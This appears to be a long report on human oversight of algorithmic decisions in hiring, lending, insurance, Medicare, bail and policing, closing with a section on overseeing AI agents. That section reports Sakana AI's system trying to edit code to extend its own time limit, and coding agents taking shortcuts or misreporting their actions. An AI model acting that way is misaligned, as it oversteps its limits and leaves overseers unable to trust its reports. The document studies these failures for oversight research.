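In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and chose how much to repay. On average, they got 61 sums right and repaid 108 points.

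The researchers trained AI systems on these results to predict who would work hard or repay. The "fair" AI used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The discriminatory AI also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone could ignore the AI's advice.

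Most of the professionals came close to ignoring the AI's ratings. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers had expected people to follow the fair AI more often than the discriminatory one, but they followed both equally. Professionals who used the fair AI rated it no fairer than the others rated the discriminatory one.

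The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over otherwise similar men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in the detailed analysis of *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a longer report on the same experiment. They describe the overall change as a weaker bias against men, and find the reversal among male professionals.

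The fair AI had less effect on nationality bias. German professionals preferred German applicants when they decided without AI, and the fair AI did not change that. Italian professionals had no such preference when they decided alone, but the discriminatory AI pushed them towards choosing Germans over their compatriots. The professionals had full authority to disagree with the AI and had been explicitly warned, but this did not reliably protect the Italian applicants.

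### What the professionals earned

Each professional's pay depended on one of the applicants they had chosen. A recruiter earned four points for each sum the hired applicant got right, minus a wage of 100 points, and a banker kept whatever the borrower repaid. This gave the professionals roughly the same interest as an employer, and none of them earned anything for treating applicants fairly. Applicants also earned money if a professional chose them, so a rejection cost a real person a few euros, although the professional saw only an ID number and a short list of characteristics.

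The table compares the applicants whom the professionals chose with those whom the AI recommended.

| Professionals | Result from applicants they chose | Result from applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
| Bankers, discriminatory AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |
| Recruiters, no AI | 59.1 correct sums | – |
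| Recruiters, fair AI | 59.9 correct sums | 61.2 correct sums |
| Recruiters, discriminatory AI | 59.9 correct sums | 64.8 correct sums |

A professional who cared only about money should have followed the AI every time, and would have earned the most with the discriminatory AI. The gains were small, however. Always following the discriminatory AI would have earned a recruiter about 84 cents more on average, and a banker 43 cents more. Even these figures may overstate the gains, because the researchers trained the AI on the same 528 people and did not test it on a separate group.

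The experiment paid every professional for performance, so it is risky to conclude from it that overseers put employers first. They might have given fairness more weight on a flat fee or with a bonus for even-handedness, but the experiment tested neither.

But the pay cannot explain much of what the professionals did, since they rejected nearly half of the advice that would have earned them more. They probably weren't giving up pay to help the applicants. The professionals received no feedback during the task and may have believed they could spot a good worker better than the AI could, although those who worked without AI did no better than chance.

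The overseers' own preferences predicted their choices better than the profit motive did. Before the task, the researchers had asked what kind of applicant each professional favoured, and only 17 per cent had called gender irrelevant. Those who said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, to about the same degree with either AI or with no AI. An early summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, in line with their discriminatory preferences. The overseers mostly followed their own ideas about who would be reliable, and served neither the notional employer nor the applicants particularly well.

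### What thirteen of them said about their employers

The evidence that overseers side with their employers comes from follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, nine Italian and four German. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, these participants saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German participant wondered whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and decided: "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

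The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals often put company interests above fairness. That is a fair summary of the interviews, but only 13 volunteers were interviewed. The choices of the other 1,398 participants can't confirm or refute the finding, because the experiment had no company policy to obey or defy. Interviewees may also have described themselves as more or less obedient than they are at work.

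Loyalty to an employer did not always favour discrimination. An Italian recruiter said avoiding it was by now more or less an obligation in recruitment. A German participant said staff could depart from an AI's suggestion if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer and judged them credible. However, most interviewees did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI. If a company has never told its employees what it expects on fairness, those who want to follow its wishes can do little about it.

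The participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. If an employer told them to override any recommendation that depended on nationality, their deference to the employer would probably help Italian applicants, but it would hurt those applicants at a company that told its staff to trust the score.

### Doctors who sign refusals for an insurer

When an American health insurer refuses a claim as medically unnecessary, a doctor usually has to approve the refusal, and that doctor often works for the insurer. The insurer saves money each time it refuses to pay for treatment that a patient wants covered.

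In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, used a system called PxDx to flag claims in which the procedure did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. Company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. According to the report, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

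Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and sped up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures. It also said that nobody went without care because of the system, since the review came after treatment. That reasonably answers the charge that patients could not get tests, but it does not help a patient who has had the test and now has to pay for it.

Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds may be defensible if the policy plainly excludes that test for that diagnosis, but then the doctor only signs the refusal. A patient whose unusual history makes the test necessary needs a doctor to read the file, which takes longer than a second. The speed suggests that the doctors gave Cigna what it wanted from the review, whether out of loyalty, habit or confidence in the software. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a class action over PxDx and allowed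 other parts to proceed.

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, alleging that it used estimates from a tool called nH Predict to cut off care that the patients' own doctors considered necessary. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The case concerns UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older and disabled people.

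The lawsuit alleges that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, but that very few patients appealed. Even if both claims are right, they don't show that 90 per cent of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The claims about staff are better evidence of whose interests employees served. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. Under such a target, an employee who sided with a patient's doctor against the tool would be doing the job badly by the company's measure.

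UnitedHealth said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. The company said it bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Similarly, according to Georgetown University's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, some Medicare Advantage plans contend that AI supports clinical decisions and reduces paperwork, while patient advocates argue that AI tools alone have made some of the decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth, but let the families pursue the claim that it had broken its contract with patients and a related claim of bad faith, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

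### A public programme that pays for refusals

The US government has written a similar conflict into its own contracts. Doctors have rarely needed advance approval to treat patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it in six states for certain services, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, invited them to use AI.

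The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment when it refuses advance approval for a service that does not meet Medicare's criteria. The payment depends on the service's average cost in the region. The company receives it only once per patient and service, and loses it if the doctor successfully resubmits the request or wins an appeal. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal.

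In an invented example, a refusal that stands earns the company $100, and a clinician's review costs it $20. Doctors or patients overturn 30 per cent of wrongful refusals, and each reversal costs the company another $20 to process. A wrongful refusal then earns $44 on average ($70 in income minus $26 in costs), while an approval earns nothing. Wrongful refusals would stop being profitable only if doctors and patients overturned at least two-thirds of them.

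CMS can change that calculation. It audits the companies' decisions and cuts payments to companies that are inaccurate or slow. Suppose a company earns $1 million from 10,000 refusals and another $4,400 from 100 wrongful ones. If the auditors noticed and CMS cut its payments by 1 per cent, the company would lose about $10,000. The strength of the audits therefore matters more than whether a clinician is present.

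The clinician's interests may also differ from the company's. CMS explains in detail how it pays the companies, but not how the companies pay their clinicians. A clinician on a fixed salary gains nothing directly from a refusal. But the salary does little to protect patients if the company keeps the clinicians who confirm most of its refusals and replaces the others.

CMS argues that the scheme discourages improper refusals. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, and the company must pay for the extra work. The pilot's supporters also have a good argument that the doctor who requests an injection may have a financial interest. Yaver (2026) criticises the pilot in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but acknowledges that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order too many. A reviewer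 who refuses a useless injection also spares the patient its risks.

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. Cohen, who works for the group, concludes that the programme's early months led to widespread delays and refusals of care, along with reports of harm to patients. Doctors and patients described similar problems in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), while federal officials said that advance approval can help to reduce fraud and contain costs.

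A later batch of records contains letters that CMS sent to the companies. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, though its agreement allowed only three. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS told Virtix Health, the Washington State contractor, that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions". Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had sent no decision letters. It blamed technical problems and a hurried start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

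These letters are better evidence of disorganisation than of disloyal clinicians. As Hanson points out, they do not show that any patient lost necessary care. But a hospital association's survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received within about two weeks.

The first study of the pilot's effects found a large drop in treatment. Researchers compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months.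 Lead author Hannah Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

The drop also doesn't measure how often reviewers refused, because some doctors may have stopped requesting treatments they expected a reviewer to reject or no longer thought worth the paperwork. If so, the pilot affected many patients whose files no clinician saw.

The pilot is still running, but its future is uncertain. About six months after the launch, CMS ordered one of the contractors to take corrective action, according to Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. Hanson reports that the temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on 11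 December 2026, so the next spending bill could end it. The amounts at stake are small so far, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* expected a modest effect in the first year because few patients use the services involved, though CMS may add more services.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Courts seldom examine what human reviewers actually do, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in April 2023. Uber had dismissed several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The drivers argued that the dismissals were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that employees in its risk team in Kraków, Poland, had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

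The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the reviewers played much more than a symbolic part in the dismissals. Uber had not established what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, or that anyone had talked to the drivers before dismissing them. The company said it was disappointed and maintained that its decisions were based on meaningful human review.

The court judged what Uber could prove, so the reviewers may have been more careful than the evidence suggested. Uber also had a legitimate reason to act, since fraud can cost passengers and honest drivers money. But a driver accused of faking trips may have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty phone or passengers who kept cancelling. A reviewer who works in another country, sees only the company's data and never hears from the driver is unlikely to discover it, so even one who sympathised with drivers would usually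 confirm the company's suspicion.

### Green's case against the mandates

Cigna and Uber both pointed to the people in their process when critics objected to the software. Green argues that human-review mandates encourage this defense. He starts from evidence that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes. If that is right, a mandate leaves most of the harm in place while making the public and legislators feel that the algorithm is safe. Agencies can then adopt systems they could not have defended on their merits.

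The clearest example is the *Loomis* ruling on the COMPAS risk score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that the score might be wrong or biased, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with that. It also upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent. If a score may only support a sentence that the judge would have chosen anyway, it has no use, because improving sentencing requires changing some sentences. Green also argues that the court, which would not have trusted the score on its own, had little evidence that a judge's oversight made it trustworthy.

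The second part of the argument is about blame. Leaders choose the system, buy it and decide how staff will use it, but the mandate makes a frontline employee oversee each decision. Detroit's police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the officers' investigation. The chief said that facial recognition had not failed, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, because they chose to use the system in a largely Black city when it was known to perform badly on Black faces.

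This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green adds that the mandate lets an institution praise the algorithm while disowning it. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its profiling of job seekers as objective and precise. When people objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" that a human had to review. Green believes mandates would weaken leaders' accountability this way even if the reviewers were good at their jobs.

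The argument is strongest where approval explicitly depended on human oversight, as in *Loomis*. It is weaker as a general claim about why agencies adopt algorithms, because nobody has compared similar agencies with and without a mandate. Without a mandate, some agencies might still have bought the software and used it with no review. Michigan did roughly that with MIDAS, with disastrous results. Abolishing the mandates without restricting the software could therefore leave claimants worse off. Green instead wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they use it.

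Green also argues that if policymakers expect staff to override an algorithm often, they should improve it or stop using it. This seems too strict. A benefits agency might know that its software handles ordinary wages well but misreads one-off payments. Sending those files to a caseworker could be sensible, at least until someone fixes the software, and it needn't hide the flaw. This becomes dangerous when an agency cannot say which mistakes it expects the caseworker to catch.

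### Can loyalty to the agency serve the public?

An overseer's loyalty to the employer can be justified when the employer is a public agency, because the agency is supposed to carry out laws that an elected legislature has passed, and its staff are supposed to follow them. Green notes that many people want to limit officials' discretion because they do not want unelected individuals to impose their own judgement and morality. A caseworker who sides with every claimant would also give away money meant for others.

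The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives this defence some support. Its overseers had no employer to answer to, and many followed their own preferences about gender and nationality. The Boston housing staff who resisted racial integration were disloyal to their agency, and Black families suffered as a result. In both cases, the people affected would have been better off with an overseer who loyally applied a firm policy against discrimination.

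Loyalty to a wrongly accused claimant and loyalty to a lawful agency should usually lead to the same decision, because the law requires the agency to pay what it owes. They conflict when the agency wants its staff to do something else. Robodebt's managers, for example, wanted debt notices, and the Australian government later accepted that the scheme had no lawful basis. Staff who obeyed those managers were helping the agency break the law, so an employee loyal to the agency's legal purpose would have had to disobey.

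The defence also assumes that somebody can hold the agency's leaders to account, and Green's argument is strongest against this assumption. Overseers can reasonably defer to a police chief who answers to the public for the choice of software. But if a mandate for human oversight lets the chief blame a detective whenever the software fails, the public loses much of its control over that choice, and the detective's deference is harder to justify.

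WISeR is a mixed case. CMS has to answer to Congress, and the Senate has voted on the pilot. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the document launching the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The warning letters show that officials were watching the contractors and threatening to withhold money from one. But the public saw those letters only because a campaign group went to court, more than six months after CMS sent them.

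The clinicians who confirm WISeR's refusals also work for the public less directly than an official would. Their employers are companies that earn money from refusals, under contracts with an agency that wants to cut wasteful spending. Patients should get the care that Medicare's coverage rules promise if the clinician is loyal to those rules, but a clinician loyal to the company could refuse a doubtful request and wait to see whether the doctor resubmits it.

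The defence is weaker still for private firms. Refusing useless treatment often keeps an insurer's premiums down for everyone else, and careful lending often protects a bank's depositors. But the firm also keeps part of what it saves by refusing a valid claim, and its managers answer to shareholders. Cigna's customers did not vote for PxDx, and a patient billed because of it would have had no easy way to find out how long the doctor had looked at the claim.

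## Do overseers fail because they lack the motive or because they lack the ability?

Reviewers may want to help claimants and still approve wrongful refusals, because they can't tell which refusals are wrong. Pay, loyalty and fear of blame affect how hard they look. But if looking harder doesn't help them tell the AI's good recommendations from its bad ones, better incentives will mostly make them slower.

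Suppose an AI recommends refusing 1,000 benefit claims, and 100 of those refusals would be wrong. Three reviewers each study every file and override any refusal that looks wrong. The skilled reviewer overrides 80 per cent of the wrongful refusals and 2 per cent of the sound ones. The average reviewer overrides 60 per cent of the wrongful refusals and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The third reviewer is guessing, and overrides 20 per cent of both.

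| Reviewer | Wrongful refusals corrected | Sound refusals overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Skilled | 80 | 18 | 38 |
| Average | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Guessing | 20 | 180 | 260 |

The average reviewer corrects more than half of the AI's mistakes but leaves the agency with more wrong decisions than it would have had with no reviewer, because sound refusals outnumber wrongful ones nine to one and even a modest rate of false objections creates many errors. When this reviewer objects, the AI is wrong only 40 per cent of the time. In the model of the overseer's choice, if an office discovers both kinds of mistake equally often, overseers have a reason to override only when they are at least 53 per cent sure the AI is wrong. The average reviewer's objections fall short of that threshold, so if this reviewer knew their own record, these sensible incentives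 would lead them to accept everything.

The harm each mistake does matters as well as the number of mistakes. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the average reviewer becomes worth having, but the guesser does not.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. A human can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or rely on it selectively enough that the two together do better than either alone. The average reviewer detects errors but does not manage the third.

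### The older evidence on ability

Green argues that overseers fail because they lack the ability. The research he gathered is dated, mostly from the 1990s to 2021, and covers risk scores, forecasts and older kinds of automation. People in these studies often ignored accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice. An algorithm could make their predictions more accurate on average, but they were usually wrong when they overrode it. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

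The usual remedies did not help much. Explaining an algorithm's output did not improve people's use of it, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. In one study this happened even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its errors. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, and some people still did not verify the output even when explicitly told to.

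Green's explanation draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

This argument is weaker when the overseer knows something the algorithm doesn't. The Allegheny screeners still had the correct records when the software miscalculated its inputs. A reviewer who phones a claimant and learns that a payment was a one-off doesn't need to predict better than the software. Green also accepts that research could somewhat improve human oversight. In some experiments, people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

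Studies with newer models suggest that checking is still hard, but they provide more evidence about how the work feels than about how many errors people catch. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with specialists in psychology and computer science. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that newer ones have overtaken, had graded 82 student answers. The participants had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds each.

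Many of the overseers tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. Some chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which resembles the "creaming" that Lipsky described. These people knew the subject, so the time limit probably hampered them more than a lack of expertise.

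### People who could see the problem but did not look

Knowing whether people can spot an error without a machine's help makes it easier to separate ability from attention. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka's team warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

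The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six, while students with one missed 2.44. The events were therefore easy to see, and the students with the aid had largely stopped watching for them. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and 23 per cent followed all six.

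The students estimated that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain what they did. The aid also improved their performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

The students took part for course credit and had little reason to stay vigilant. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what participants were accountable for. Participants made fewer errors of both kinds when accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is some of the best evidence that motive matters, because the participants' eyesight and training were the same in every condition.

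Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights with similar traps and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots already answer for their mistakes at work, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more, but this is only a correlation, since a conscientious pilot would probably do both. More experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation failed to announce.

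*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias that call for different remedies. In the weak form, people follow the machine without looking at easily available evidence. In the strong form, they see contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. During the 2003 Iraq War, for example, American operators of the Patriot missile system had noticed that some of its displays were wrong, but they still accepted its classification of friendly aircraft as threats, and three aircrew died.

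Rewards and accountability are best suited to the weak form, because they give people a reason to look. They do less for someone who has already looked and trusts the machine's judgement over their own. That person needs reasons to trust their own judgement, such as a record of the situations in which the machine has been wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. The errors of the student graders who had 15 seconds per answer may belong in that category.

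### Bail judges who beat the algorithm, and the majority who did not

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides some of the strongest evidence on ability. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, along with a recommendation to release or detain. The judges often override the recommendation, and the paper tests whether their overrides improved on the algorithm.

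Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Simply counting released defendants who misbehave would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so take more risks. A judge who overrides the algorithm only out of a general preference for leniency or severity should do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison, so a judge who does worse is choosing the wrong people to release. This removes one important motive, and the remaining differences mostly reflect skill.

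Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. But judges were assigned to cases almost at random, so they faced similar defendants. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing stricter judges with more lenient ones, and got similar results when they changed the estimation method.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10 per cent beat it, so doing better was hard but possible. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

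The better judges overrode the algorithm no more often than the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about as much experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state.

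The survey results complicate the idea that judges detain people mainly to avoid blame. Judges made harsher decisions after another defendant was arrested for a violent crime, which looks like self-protection. But the weaker judges reacted much more strongly than the skilled ones, who presumably had just as much reason to fear bad publicity. Some of what looks like fear may be a failure to recognise that the earlier case was irrelevant.

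The comparison does not measure effort, so some of the weaker judges may have listened less carefully. Elections provide a partial test of this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants barely changed. The strong incentive created by public scrutiny changed these judges' decisions without making them noticeably more accurate.

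That result does not show that all incentives would fail, since voters notice wrongful releases much more than needless detentions. An incentive that treated the two mistakes equally might encourage judges to think harder. But strong incentives don't guarantee good judgement. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had money at stake in their choices, and without an AI they still did no better than chance.

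The bail study suggests that choosing the right overseers could matter more than motivating them. If the weaker 90 per cent of judges had followed the algorithm, they could have released the same number of defendants with fewer missed hearings and arrests, but requiring the other 10 per cent to follow it would have lost the city the benefit of their judgement. Giving every judge the same power to override does not account for this difference. Laux and Ruschemeier mention the possibility of testing people's susceptibility to bias before choosing them for a role. A court could also examine each judge's past overrides, although it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

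### Advice that confirms a hunch

Officials may also accept or reject advice depending on whether it matches what they already believe. In *"Just like I thought"* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The recommendations either matched or contradicted the officers' professional intuition, and some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations more when they matched their intuition, but explanations made no difference to their trust.

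These officers did not follow the machine blindly. An officer with good intuition could therefore reject a faulty recommendation that went against it. But an officer who wrongly suspects a neighbourhood would reject advice that could have corrected the suspicion and accept advice that confirmed it.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for a more harmful version of this pattern. In the first, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, replicated that result and also found that people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a social group. It made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

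The stereotype effect did not appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, people can restrain this habit when they are aware of it and have a reason to do so. But civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and the experiment does not show whether their alertness lasted.

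An incentive to be accurate would help only officials who suspect their hunches might be wrong. It would make an official who is confident in a false belief follow that belief even more firmly. Such an official needs to learn how past cases turned out, including those where following the hunch was a mistake.

### Why oversight needs four things at once

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers need both motive and ability. In their account, overseers are effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and what to do about it), the self-control to decide on an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions. The European Data Protection Supervisor later adapted these four conditions for its guidance.

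Suppose a British university uses an AI to rank applicants, and a German applicant has an average grade of 1.0, the best possible in Germany. The AI reads it as the worst grade and ranks the applicant last. An admissions officer is supposed to catch such mistakes.

If the admissions committee ignores objections to the ranking, the officer has no causal power to help. An officer who sees only the ranking, or doesn't know how German grades work, lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake. An officer too exhausted to concentrate by the three-hundredth file lacks self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense. An officer might also understand the mistake and leave it alone, perhaps to go home early or out of dislike for foreign applicants. The applicant loses the place in every case, but a bonus for catching errors would directly address only the last one, and only if it outweighed the wish to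 go home or the dislike.

The conditions also affect one another. Sterz and colleagues expect motivation to improve overseers' intentions and to help them stay attentive and informed. A motivated officer might look up the German grading system, but would have no more power over the committee. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. Overseers who expect the committee to ignore them may therefore stop trying to understand the file.

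Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for what happens. It would be fair to blame an officer who noticed the mistake and did nothing, but not one who had no power to act or no way to know. An agency that disciplines all of them equally would be using the blameless officers as a moral crumple zone. The theory consists of definitions and plausible suggestions, so it does not show how often each condition is missing in practice.

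Some jobs make it hard for an overseer to have fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must pick the best candidates and also oversee the fairness of the AI that ranks them. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to interview people who appear less suitable, the manager can't do both tasks well. Paying the manager more for doing one task well would lead to worse performance on the other.

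### Long, fast and mostly correct

AI agents make oversight harder. An agent takes a goal from its user, breaks it into steps, and carries them out by running code, editing files or using websites. A welfare reviewer checks a single recommendation, but an agent's overseer may have to follow hundreds of actions that happen faster than they can read.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) identify a gap between what the user asks for, what the agent plans and what it does. For example, in 2024 Sakana AI tested a system meant to automate scientific research. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A reviewer who saw only the finished result would not have known that the system had tried this.

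Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. Some agents seemed to have completed a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used mismatched data. The researchers had to examine logs and intermediate steps as well as the final output to discover this. They had the expertise to find errors, and they had a motive because their job was to measure the agents' performance. Few overseers in a busy office have time to check one result that closely.

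*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what happens when people do not have that time. Agents ask for permission to continue so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Experienced software developers rely on an agent's plan to tell them what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Agents can also misreport their own actions, so reading their explanations is not always enough.

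These failures are useful evidence because the overseer is often also the person who wants the work done. A developer who lets an agent change their own project has to deal with the damage if it breaks something, so they have much less of a conflict of interest than an insurer's doctor reviewing a patient's claim. If developers still approve changes without reading them, misplaced loyalty can't be the main reason. They may be reasonably betting that checking is more trouble than the occasional mistake, or they may be unable to keep up.

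Passi and Singh argue that an agent that is right most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Greater accuracy would cause trouble even for a reviewer who never became complacent. Suppose the AI in the benefits agency improves until only 10 of its 1,000 refusals are wrong. The skilled reviewer still spots 80 per cent of the wrongful refusals and still objects to 2 per cent of the sound ones. The reviewer therefore corrects eight mistakes and makes about 20 new ones, leaving 22 wrong decisions instead of the AI's 10. The reviewer is as able and diligent as before, but has gone from being a great help to doing more harm than good, at least if both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

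Reviewers could adapt by objecting only when the evidence is very strong, but they would have to know how much the AI has improved. They may also lose skill as they do less of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links heavy use of automation to weaker critical thinking and declining expertise. Theirs is a position paper, and part of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. But the concern is plausible, so an overseer who is able today may not be able in three years.

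Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think at important moments. They want employers to rotate overseers before they tire and make sure they keep practicing their skills. Passi and Singh add that users need better ways to restrict an agent before it starts. For instance, a rule that it can't delete files protects them even when nobody is watching.

### Which failures incentives could repair

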